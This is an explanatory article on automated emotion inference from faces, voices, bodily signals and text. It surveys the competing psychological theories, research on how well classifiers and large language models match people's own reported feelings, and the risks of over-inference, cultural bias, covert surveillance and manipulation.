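# Misuse of Automated Emotion Inference: Over-Reading, Cultural Bias, Surveillance and Manipulation

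## What is automated emotion inference, and how can it be misused?

Automated emotion inference is the use of software to judge what a person feels. The software may work from a written message, a face on camera, a voice, a pulse, or behaviour such as typing rhythm. It may produce a single word, a score or a written description. Carmakers, clinics, call centres, schools, shops and police forces have shown interest in it. Most researchers call it emotion recognition and the wider field affective computing, while the European Union's AI Act uses a narrower category that covers only inferences from bodily data. "Inference" is more exact than "recognition" because nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so a system has to conclude them from something else.

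At an OpenAI event on 13 May 2024, a researcher showed ChatGPT his face and asked what he was feeling. According to Prégent's *Emotional privacy* (2026), the model replied that he seemed happy and cheerful, with a big smile and perhaps some excitement. This reply combined two kinds of claim. The smile was a detected expression, which anyone could check against the video. The happiness was an inference about his state, and people also smile out of politeness or nerves, or because they are on stage. Psychologists have long disputed how much an expression reveals about a feeling. If the software had gone on to call him a safe driver or a promising employee, it would have been predicting his conduct, which would require evidence that people in a good mood drive or work better.

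Products often move from one of these claims to the next. Prégent describes systems that can get a person removed from a sporting event before they have done anything, because their expression, gait or eye movements look "pre-criminal". *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviewed 43 articles on the subject and found a recurring worry that the technology is moving from recognising feelings towards predicting, and perhaps controlling, behaviour.

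### From signal to decision

An emotion inference system starts with a signal, which may be video, sound, text, or a reading from a skin sensor. It then needs features, which are measurable properties of the signal that might relate to emotion. Many early systems for faces relied on the Facial Action Coding System, the psychologist Paul Ekman's catalogue of visible muscle movements, and calculated how far key points on a face had moved from their neutral position. Engineers could then write rules by hand. Prégent's example is a rule that returns "surprise" whenever the heart rate exceeds 120, the eyes are wide and the mouth is open. Machine learning replaced such rules with patterns learned from labelled examples, though engineers still picked the features. Deep learning, the current method, finds both features and patterns in the raw data. It usually performs better, but nobody can easily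 trace how the system reached its result.

Before training, the builders must also choose which emotion words or scales the system can use, and someone must label thousands of examples with them. The finished system then produces an output for each new person, such as "80% afraid, 10% surprised, 5% angry, 5% sad", and updates it from moment to moment. These percentages are scores divided among the labels the builders chose, although they look like direct measurements. A person whose real state is not on the list will still get numbers.

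The last step is a decision, such as a car sounding an alarm, a teacher slowing the lesson down or an insurer raising a premium. The same output can lead to any of these, so what happens to the person depends only partly on the model's accuracy. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), Reynolds and Picard argued that a designer makes ethical choices when deciding which emotions a system will recognise, who can see the results and what they may do with them.

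### The label schemes

The oldest scheme in common use has a few basic emotions, such as Ekman's six: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Ekman's list suits engineers because human labelling is expensive and six categories need fewer examples than sixty. It also came with a theory that each emotion has its own facial pattern everywhere in the world. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, regards that theory as largely discredited, but still sees a place for categories such as joy or guilt in work on language, since people talk about their feelings in those terms.

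Only one of Ekman's six basic emotions is plainly positive, which makes the list a poor fit for ordinary conversation. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built a finer scheme for text, with 27 emotions plus "neutral", and applied it to about 58,000 Reddit comments. The emotions include gratitude, admiration, remorse, annoyance, embarrassment and relief. They chose the categories to cover what people on Reddit express while keeping overlap low. *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark for emotion in video and speech, still uses the scheme. The labels are not equally dependable, though. In the Reddit comments, admiration appeared 30 times as often as grief, and grief was among the emotions the labellers agreed on least.

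Other researchers drop categories and place a feeling on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal (some papers say "activation") from calm to excited, and dominance from feeling controlled to feeling in control. Anger and fear are close on the first two scales, since both are unpleasant and agitated, but dominance helps tell them apart. Scales handle mixed or mild states better than a forced choice between categories does, but a position on three scales doesn't show what a person is angry about, or whether a feeling is closer to grief or to shame.

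### Who says what a person feels

A first-party label comes from the person whose emotion it is, while a third-party label comes from an observer, human or machine. Most training data carries third-party labels because it is far easier for a company to hire strangers to label a million posts than to find a million authors. In the GoEmotions dataset, three raters read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no label in common. The raters, all native English speakers in India, did not see the author's name or the forum where the comment had appeared. At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but three or more did so on only 31%. Missing context is part of the difficulty. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a paper on training emotion classifiers, cites an analysis in which more labels fitted these comments when context was absent.

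Mohammad separates what a speaker feels, what the speaker tries to convey, and what a listener perceives. Labels from third parties capture what the labelers perceive. A system trained on them learns to predict what observers would say, and a high test score means it agrees with observers.

Two experiments show how much other people's and models' readings of emotion can differ from a person's own. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label 729 of their own posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. Neither the people nor the models matched the users' own labels well, although the models came closer. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that observers had rated and tested them on monologues whose speakers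 had rated themselves. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, one model scored 0.48 for arousal against observers' ratings of the monologues and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Agreement with the speakers was better for valence, at around 0.3 for most models. It rose as high as 0.8 for a general language model on the passages that mattered most to the speaker personally, but the same model had selected those passages, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

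First-party labels, in which people report their own feelings, also have faults. People misremember, and the wording of a question can shift their answers. In one of the datasets that El-Tawil and colleagues used, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and their ratings agreed much better with observers' ratings, perhaps because by then they were partly observers too. Prégent contrasts emotion inference with detecting dogs in photographs, where a person can check each picture to see whether the system was right. No comparable check exists for a feeling. Self-reports are still a better guide to what someone feels than observers' labels, and they are the only labels the person has chosen to give.

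### Classifiers and general language models

A dedicated classifier is trained for a single task. Demszky and colleagues took BERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on their labelled comments so that it could assign the 28 categories to new ones. It cannot output "homesick", because that is not one of the categories. Before large language models, each new dataset usually needed its own model of this kind, according to *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) add in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that a model trained for sentiment (positive or negative) could not handle humour.

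A general language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns to continue text of every sort and can infer emotions without being built to do so. If someone asks why a friend went quiet at dinner, it may say that she sounds hurt and a little ashamed, and explain why. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) found that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 broadly agreed with people on questions about emotion. The results are less impressive with video and sound. In *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that general models without special training often do worse on emotion than on other tasks that combine text, images and sound.

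Engineers can also chain general models together. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 general models in *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models*. In their best arrangement, one model wrote down emotional clues from the video and another did the same for the audio. A third then read both sets of clues with the subtitles and named the emotions in its own words. Some systems fall between the classifier and the general model. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one such system, a language model with extra training for emotion. It can use any word, and its training rewards words that fall near the right place on an "emotion wheel", a diagram of related feelings.

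Misuse can be harder to notice when emotions are inferred by a general assistant rather than a dedicated classifier. A company that buys a classifier knows that the system infers emotions, can read its list of labels and can measure its errors against a test set. A general assistant may infer feelings unasked during another task, such as drafting an email to a manager. Its prose also comes without a confidence score, and a fluent explanation can make a guess sound like an observation.

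### From affective computing to multimodal models

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field of affective computing. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", so the field included influencing emotions from the start. The book proposed uses in teaching, the arts and preventive medicine. Its chapter "Potential Concerns" included sections on privacy, lie detection and centralised recognition and control. Picard's research group at the MIT Media Lab later published a pledge to protect users through encryption, informed consent and methods that avoid storing sensitive data.

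Many people found the idea ludicrous in the 1990s, as Picard (2010) recalled in a later article also called *Affective Computing*. Some early work at MIT, such as Healey (2000), *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, used signals from the body. Companies then focused on the face, for which Ekman's theory proposed a short list of emotions with patterns that a programmer could encode. By 2016, Amazon and Microsoft were selling software that they claimed could read emotions from faces. Many of the training images were close-ups, without context, of people acting out an emotion on instruction.

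Multimodal systems, which combine face, voice, words and sometimes heart or brain signals, were partly a response to those weaknesses. Kopernica, which the company Neurologyca launched in 2025, tracks more than 790 points on the body. Much of the research has since shifted to language models that accept images and sound. Estimates of the industry's size differ widely. One put it at $37 billion by 2026, and another put it above $50 billion by the end of 2024.

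### What defenders want it for

One argument for automated emotion inference is its use in health care. People are bad at remembering how they felt last week, and a record of their moods can help a clinician treat some conditions. Researchers have also tried to detect depression and suicide risk from language, hoping to get support to people in crisis sooner. Mohammad accepts such uses where the system assists an expert who has other sources of information, but asks what should happen once the system flags someone as high-risk.

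Accessibility is among the oldest arguments for automated emotion inference. Developers have built games and a "smart mirror" to help autistic children practise recognising expressions, and other tools aim to help people whose illness makes feelings hard to show or read. Health professionals who took part in an early study of the mirror worried that its range of emotions was too narrow and that children might find it uncomfortable. For road safety, *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Ali and colleagues, 2022) points to systems that watch drivers for fatigue, stress and inattention. These systems have an advantage over much of the field because drowsiness shows in behaviour and a false alarm does little harm.

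Mohammad also defends emotion inference more generally, arguing that machines that talk with people need some ability to detect anger or sadness, or they will respond offensively. Like machine translation, emotion inference can be useful without deep understanding, though Mohammad thinks the standard should be higher because feelings are so personal.

### Four risks

Over-inference means attributing an emotion that the evidence does not support, or inferring, even correctly, a feeling that the person did not choose to disclose. In one of Mohammad's examples, an insurer analyses a customer's social media posts, concludes that the customer probably has a mental health condition, and raises the premium. The customer pays more because of an illness they don't have if the conclusion is wrong, and even if it is right, the insurer has learned something that the customer never told it.

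Cultural bias is the systematic error a system makes when it applies one culture's norms of feeling and expression to people from another. According to Katirai's review, this commonly happens when white Western annotators label the data and companies then use the resulting software around the world.

Emotion inference can be misused for covert monitoring even when its readings are accurate. Latif and colleagues describe sensors at shop entrances, in aisles and at checkouts that register how individual shoppers react. A shopper who doesn't know about the sensors can't refuse the reading or correct it.

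Emotional manipulation is influencing people by exploiting or altering their feelings in ways that bypass their judgement. An advertiser might wait to show someone an advertisement until a system infers that they are lonely or distressed. The risks can compound, as when a shop covertly monitors its customers to time an offer.

Some misuse is deliberate, as when a government scans posts for hostility in order to find and persecute dissidents, or an agency runs lie detection on whole crowds without a warrant. But much of the harm needs no bad intent. Mohammad observes that buyers often assume an off-the-shelf system measures what they care about when its builders designed it for something else, and that a system which recognises only common ways of showing emotion treats other ways as abnormal. A ban on malicious purposes would not cover either problem, or changes of use after installation.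 For example, a camera that watches a truck driver for fatigue can prevent a crash, but its recordings can also let an employer track the driver's moods through every shift, whether or not anyone planned that when installing it.

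## What can a face, voice or pulse reveal about emotion?

A camera, microphone or pulse sensor can detect a feeling only if the feeling goes with some change in the face, voice or body. Psychologists have argued for about a century over how regular those changes are. The two main theories also differ on what even a perfect sensor could reveal.

### Two theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory goes back to Charles Darwin, who saw facial expressions as an adaptation that helps humans communicate. Paul Ekman built on this with research in several cultures. According to *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on expressions, Ekman argued that people everywhere have the same six basic emotions and can recognise them in a face, and that more complex emotions are combinations of these six.

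Current proponents of the theory think each emotion has a typical set of facial movements, called a prototype, and that real expressions vary around it. For anger, the prototype is furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, though they do not think every angry person scowls. If someone smiles in anger, proponents attribute the smile to something separate from the emotion, such as an effort to hide it or a social rule about what people may show. Some, including the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner, have extended the list to 20 or more emotions, among them awe and embarrassment, whose expressions may also involve the voice and posture.

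According to the theory of constructed emotion, associated mainly with Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University, "anger" names a varied group of events, each of which the brain constructs in the moment from past experience and the present situation. An angry person may scowl, laugh or keep a straight face, depending on what they are trying to achieve and who is watching. On this theory, the variation is part of the emotion, and there is no underlying standard expression.

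Attempts to reconcile basic emotion theory with constructed emotion theory have made little progress. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger proposed that basic emotion theory explains states of the body while constructed emotion theory explains feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, subtitled "More Than a Feeling".

If emotions have prototypical facial expressions, software that measures facial movement finely enough could identify many emotions, though it would fail on the exceptions. If Barrett is right, measuring the face more finely won't help much, because the missing information is in the situation.

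Someone can accept that emotions evolved and still doubt that software can read them from faces. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, which takes an evolutionary view, lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude as emotions that seem to have no distinctive facial expression. On this account, whether an emotion has a visible sign depends on whether showing it to others did our ancestors more good than harm.

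### Reliability and specificity

The most thorough review of the evidence on faces is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues. They tested the "common view", the everyday belief that a scowl shows anger and a smile shows happiness, and did not try to judge between the theories. They acknowledged that some of their own earlier papers had relied on the common view.

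Their test uses two measures. Reliability is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present, for example how often angry people scowl. Specificity is how rarely the expression appears when the emotion is absent. To infer anger from a scowl, a system needs the probability that a scowling person is angry, which depends on both measures and on how common anger is.

Suppose a camera system labels anyone who scowls as angry, and it records 1,000 people, 100 of whom are angry (these numbers are invented). If 35% of the angry people scowl, the system detects 35 and misses 65. If 10% of the other 900 also scowl, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, it produces 90 false alarms. Only 35 of the 125 people it labels angry, or 28%, are actually angry. If every angry person scowled, that figure would still be only 53%, because the 90 false alarms would remain. If instead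 nobody but the original 35 scowled, the system would produce no false alarms but would still miss 65 angry people.

Barrett and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier research, counting 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They also asked whether results hold across different groups of people and situations, and whether anything besides the face confirms the supposed emotion. Studies almost never check this last point. In one early experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and reported their scowls as expressions of anger. Members of the team later concluded that the same facial movements go with distress in general.

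### How often angry people scowl

The main figures in the 2019 review come from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier research, that covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. Most of the studies exposed people to something meant to provoke an emotion and recorded how their faces moved. The expected expression appeared 22% of the time on average, and from 11% to 35% of the time for individual emotions. In an earlier version of the analysis, every expression tested except the one for fear appeared more often than chance would predict. So faces carry some information about feelings, but usually too little to identify a specific emotion.

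Estimates suggest that people usually don't scowl when they are angry. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said they scowl about 25% of the time. More recent accounts put the figure at about 35%. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives that figure for people in urban cultures and includes partial scowls.

Specificity is harder to estimate because most studies didn't report how often people made the expression without feeling the emotion. Some evidence counts against the common view that a Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced one in a first field study, and 25 of 119 did in a second. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

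Older research made faces look much easier to read, partly because much of it used posed expressions. People asked to show anger or fear produce the textbook expression far more often than people who are actually angry or afraid. A pose shows what someone believes an emotion looks like. Babies, at least, hardly ever see the exaggerated faces common in this research, according to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*.

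The emotion people see in a face depends partly on the answers they are offered. Many experiments asked people to match a photograph to one of a few emotion words, and most chose "anger" for a scowl. When researchers instead supplied stories about determination or puzzlement, people saw those states in the same scowls. Emotion software has often combined two weaknesses, training on posed faces and a short list of output words.

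Even professional actors don't keep to the textbook expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

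By 2019, the best programs agreed with expert human coders on individual facial muscle movements more than 90% of the time if the face was well lit, posed and seen from the front. In a 2017 contest with less controlled pictures, accuracy was below 83%. Programs have probably improved since then, but more accurate measurement does not change how often angry people lower their eyebrows.

### The reply from large video studies

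Defenders of universal expressions can argue that laboratories are a poor place to test the idea. A short film clip rarely makes anyone furious, and a list of six emotions leaves out most facial expressions. A better test would be to observe people in many countries at moments that matter to them.

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) tested whether particular expressions go with particular social situations, such as weddings and sporting competitions, across cultures. They used a deep neural network to analyse about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*. They chose video because it gives a more direct view of expressive behaviour than a survey, and machine learning made it possible to process enough of it, according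 to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). Each of the 16 expressions had its own set of associated situations, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. In a University of California article by Anwar, Keltner said that the result supports Darwin's theory of universal expression.

This is serious evidence that facial expressions follow patterns shared by much of humanity. But the study compared expressions with situations, without asking the people in the clips what they felt. The 70% is a measure of how similar the pattern is across regions, not of how often software can read an emotion correctly.

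The finding also offers less support for emotion-reading cameras than it first appears to. If an expression is common at weddings, knowing that a person is at a wedding helps to interpret it. But in a job interview or a classroom, everyone is in the same situation, and the system has to tell one person's feelings from another's. The study did not test whether expressions make that possible. The result is also consistent with constructed emotion theory, which expects expressions to vary with context.

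In a later study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 5,833 participants in six countries imitate expressions from 4,659 natural photographs and rate them, in their own languages, for 48 emotions and mental states. Using a neural network trained on the results, they identified 28 dimensions of meaning, well beyond six basic emotions. This supports software that predicts how people will interpret a face. The research involved Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-inference software. What a face conveys to others can still differ from what the person feels, and how much those meanings vary between cultures is a further problem.

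In 2026, Barrett returned to the subject with an analysis of machine-learning research from both camps. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises the conclusion that the models could not settle the argument because they reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers had built into them. Software with a fixed list of emotions will find them even in a painting. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The analysis proposes testing the same varied data under each theory and including voice, words and context, which would be fair to both sides even though Barrett is a party to the dispute.

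People overestimated what faces reveal before they used software to read them. A Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes indicated guilt. InternetUA reports that Barrett and colleagues' conclusions about what a face can show helped stop the execution in 2022, although an appeals court refused to overturn the verdict in 2026.

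### Voice

Speech conveys emotion through the words and how the speaker says them, including pitch, loudness and pace. Recordings differ in how clearly the words alone reveal the emotion, and researchers have rarely measured this, as *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A system might therefore do well on a test of "voice" mainly by relying on the words.

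El-Tawil and colleagues tested some models that used only the sound and others that used only the transcript, which helps to separate the effect of tone from that of words. The sound-only model matched observers' ratings of arousal clearly better than the text models did, but on natural monologues the text models were better at matching ratings of valence. The table shows how well the sound-only model, which was trained on podcasts, did on different recordings (1 is perfect agreement).

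| Recordings | Whose ratings the model had to match | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | Observers | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Acted conversations | Observers | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Acted conversations | The speakers, after watching themselves | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Natural monologues | Observers | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Natural monologues | The speakers, right after talking | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The model is only part of the reason for the drop in the last row, because human observers' ratings of arousal in the monologues did not agree with the speakers' own ratings either. Perhaps the speakers' arousal wasn't audible, or one rating for about two minutes of speech was too crude to capture it. In either case, a better model of what listeners hear would not have solved the problem.

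The sound-only model's score for valence on the monologues fell from 0.26 to 0.04 after further training on the actors' ratings of themselves, even though training on speakers' own ratings is the obvious remedy. El-Tawil and colleagues suspect that what the model learned from acted speech did not carry over to natural speech.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and wearables

Signals from inside the body seem more promising because people can't easily fake them. Most of these signals reflect the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch calms it and saves energy. Two common measures are heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

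*The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* describes some clear patterns in earlier research linking emotion to the autonomic nervous system, with the sympathetic branch dominant in fear, anxiety and anger, and the parasympathetic branch dominant in relief, contentment and sadness. Yet even if these patterns held every time, they would not distinguish fear from anger, or sadness from relief. A sensor could detect that a person's body was ready for action, but not whether the person wanted to fight or run away.

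Barrett and colleagues cite pooled results from hundreds of experiments that show no reliable link between a particular emotion and a particular set of bodily changes. In anger, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other emotional states. Single studies often report a distinctive pattern for each emotion, but later studies find different patterns, even with the same methods and similar participants.

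According to *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, believers in bodily "fingerprints" of emotion attribute the variation to people controlling their reactions, to random noise, and to the difficulty of producing intense emotions in a laboratory. They may be partly right, but people at work or in a shop also control their reactions and seldom feel intense emotion, so a product used there would have the same problem.

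Using a single sensor adds a further difficulty. The two branches of the autonomic nervous system can act independently, so researchers cannot work out the activity of one from the other, according to *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*. A person's heart may also beat faster because they have climbed stairs or drunk coffee.

Newer devices combine signals to try to get round this. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a stretchy patch about the size of a plaster, developed at Penn State University, whose makers believe it can detect emotions people try to hide. The patch may well detect that someone with a blank expression is agitated. To show that it also identifies the hidden emotion, its makers would have to compare its readings with what wearers say they feel, in situations where the wearers really have something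 to hide.

To make sensors more useful, Barrett and colleagues suggest recording one person's face, voice, posture and bodily signals across many situations, along with the surroundings and the person's own account of each moment. Signals that mean little on their own might then be informative together. This could be done with a patient who agrees to several months of recording, but not with a stranger who walks past a camera.

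### What recent multimodal models have shown

General AI models can now process video, sound and text together, so in principle they can use the context that older face-reading software lacked. They have also made emotion inference much easier to carry out. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) notes that a user can describe the task in ordinary language, with no training data or special hardware. It also warns that companies can update or withdraw these models, so last year's test result may not apply to the model now running under the same name.

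A model's measured accuracy depends on what testers compare its answers with. In a small trial for the *EmoS* benchmark, Gemini-3 and Qwen-3-omni-flash both got fewer than 70% of clips right when choosing among six emotions and "neutral". Human annotators supplied the correct answers, so these scores too measure agreement with observers.

Tests against people's own reports are much rarer. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two sets of speech recordings in which speakers had rated themselves on scales such as arousal and valence, and one set consists of acted conversations. The general language models in their experiment were given transcripts, without sound or video. On the natural monologues, one model's agreement with the speakers' own ratings was 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal. Its agreement on valence was high for the most personal passages but almost zero for the least personal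 ones. A model that also used sound and video might do better, but agreement with annotators can't establish that.

Even if a system inferred the same label a person would give their own emotion, it would miss a lot. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026), participants chose emotion words and then described their feelings in a journal or to a chatbot. For many, the word they picked was only a starting point. One participant chose "Energetic" and "Excited", then wrote in the journal that the excitement came from finally solving a problem after a struggle.

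### How far each signal can be trusted

Video of a face can provide evidence of movement, such as a smile or eyes that keep closing. Fatigue is more realistic to detect than most emotions because repeated eye closure is visible. Video can also help predict how an expression will come across to other people, which is useful to an actor or someone practising a speech. It is much weaker evidence that a particular person is angry.

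"Arousal" can mean several things. A microphone can pick up how agitated someone sounds, and a skin sensor can pick up how activated their body is, but neither is the same as how agitated the person feels. Body readings are most informative when compared with the same person's usual level, alongside some record of what else was going on.

People's words are a better guide than their face, voice or pulse to whether they feel good or bad, particularly when the subject is personal. To identify the specific emotion, a system usually needs information about what has happened to the person and what it means to them, and the surest way to get it is to ask them.

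## Do language models read too much emotion into text?

A language model has an advantage over a camera because it works from people's words, but it can still infer too much. Suppose an employee writes to a colleague, "Fine, I'll redo the slides tonight", and a model describes the writer as angry. Nothing in the message favours anger over tiredness or plain agreement, so the model has over-inferred in the evidential sense. Now suppose the employee is angry but hiding it, and the model detects this by comparing the message with earlier ones. The model is correct, but it has over-inferred in the privacy sense, because the employee chose not to disclose the feeling.

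Researchers can test for evidential over-inference by asking writers which emotions they felt or meant to express, then counting any others the model infers. Over-inference in the privacy sense is harder to test because researchers need a record of feelings that people left out of their writing, so most of the available evidence is about the evidential sense.

### Models against authors

Li and colleagues directly tested whether language models read too much emotion into text. They asked 123 Americans to upload 729 of their own social media posts from the past year and tick every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the 28 GoEmotions labels, which include "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three of them matched the author in age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of those respects. Five models from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini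 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) labelled the same screenshots of the posts. Li and colleagues then took a majority vote among the models and among each set of strangers.

Precision is the share of the reader's named emotions that the author also ticked. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the reader finds. Across the 28 labels, the models averaged a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.50. The matched strangers averaged the same precision but a recall of 0.29, and the unmatched strangers did slightly worse on both, at 0.36 and 0.24.

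The models found more of the emotions that the posts' authors had ticked, but they also named more that the authors had not. At these rates, if the authors ticked 100 emotions across a set of posts, the matched strangers would find 29 of them and name about 47 others, while the models would find 50 and name about 82 others. These counts are rough because the rates are averages over 28 labels of very different frequency.

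A model can beat human readers overall and still over-label because the usual overall score, F1, combines precision and recall. A reader who names more emotions at the same precision always gets a higher F1. The models scored 0.40 and the matched strangers 0.32. The extra correct labels may be worth the extra errors to a researcher summarising thousands of posts, but they don't help a person whom a model has wrongly labelled as resentful.

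The majority vote probably exaggerates the gap in recall. An emotion usually counted for the matched strangers only if at least two of the three picked it. If one saw joy in a post, another excitement and the third pride, none of those labels counted. The models agreed with one another more often, so they lost fewer labels this way.

The clearest sign of over-reading is that the models almost never chose "neutral". Their majority vote was "neutral" for one of the 729 posts (0.1%), while authors chose it for about 46 of their posts (6.3%). Matched and unmatched strangers chose it for 4.1% and 4.4%.

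Some authors may have understated the emotion in their posts. Among the worst mismatches, Li and colleagues found many posts whose authors had ticked "neutral" even though the text contained emotional language. They also judged that 9.2% of the authors' labels clearly did not fit the post, but kept them in the analysis because no outsider can establish what an author felt. In the opposite case, one author introduced a pet dove, Toki, in a single cheerful line but ticked love, excitement and optimism. A model that named all three would have matched the author's labels, but mostly by guessing how people feel about their pets, which goes beyond the evidence in the text.

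Confusion between similar emotions explains only part of the error. Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups, so that mistaking excitement for joy no longer counted as an error. The models' precision rose to only 0.57, compared with 0.55 for both sets of strangers. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely changed their results.

### Models against other readers

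A larger experiment with newer models shows which emotions they tend to add. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 640,000 responses from four models to 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, which people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance. Each model judged each text 40 times, at several levels of randomness, so that the spread of its answers could be compared with the spread of human labels.

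Those human labels come from readers, not authors, so an excess in this experiment means that a model labeled more emotion than readers did. Readers can agree with one another and still be wrong about what the author felt. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland to share and label social media posts that combined text and images, then had three other people label each of 1,440 posts. The readers' labels matched one another better (an F1 of 0.57) than they matched the author's (0.47). In the customer service chats studied in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between customers' and observers' labels was only about 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

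Inoshita and colleagues measured the gap between models and readers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Let *p* be the readers' distribution over the labels, *q* the model's, and *m* the average of the two. Then

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ D(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ D(*q* ‖ *m*), where D(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ / *m*ₖ)

and the sum runs over every label *k*.

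For example, two of three readers might label a comment neutral and the third label it annoyance, while the model answers "annoyance" every time. The average *m* is then one-third neutral and two-thirds annoyance. For the readers, D is ⅔ log₂ 2 + ⅓ log₂ ½, or ⅓. For the model, D is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585. The divergence is half their sum, or about 0.46. A model that always answered "neutral" would have a lower divergence, about 0.19, because it would agree with two of the three readers.

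In the experiment, the average divergence on the Reddit comments ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, so a typical gap was at least about as large as the one in this example. Even where all the readers had agreed, the models' averages were between 0.31 and 0.56. But the measure is symmetrical, so it doesn't show whether a model adds emotion or misses it. If the readers had all chosen annoyance and the model had answered "neutral" two-thirds of the time, the result would again be 0.46. Telling the two errors apart requires comparing the labels one by one.

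| Model | Excess use of "neutral" | Excess use of "disapproval" | Divergence from readers | Lowest divergence after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.12 | +0.18 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | +0.16 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.14 | +0.27 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.16 | +0.02 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Three of the models used "disapproval" far more than the readers did. Inoshita and colleagues write that the same three under-used "neutral" by 0.12 to 0.14, but their full results show a gap of only 0.04 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the excess disapproval may come from how the labels were counted. The readers' figures are shares that add up to one for each comment, while the models' figures appear to count every emotion in full when a response names several. That could inflate the models' figures for emotions, but it can't explain why they used "neutral"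 less than the readers did.

The averages also may not hold for Reddit as a whole, because no two readers shared a label on a quarter of the sampled comments, compared with about 6% of comments in the full dataset.

Qwen3-8B, by contrast, over-used "neutral". Its answers were closest to the readers', but mainly because it avoided large errors. On EmoBank it again had the smallest average error because its ratings stayed near the middle of each scale, but they followed the readers' valence ratings less closely than the other three models' ratings did. A model can avoid over-reading by mostly choosing "neutral" or mid-scale ratings, which protects the person concerned but doesn't help a company that needs to know which customers are upset.

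### Why "neutral" is hard to recognise

Some emotions come with particular words. People who feel grateful tend to write "thanks", and people who feel love often say so. Inoshita and colleagues scored each label by how close its texts were in meaning to the label's name and how often they contained a word associated with that emotion. Across labels, this score had a correlation of 0.51 with how well the models agreed with readers. The models' answers correlated with readers' at 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but at no more than 0.15 for approval, because approval often depends on what the writer is responding to.

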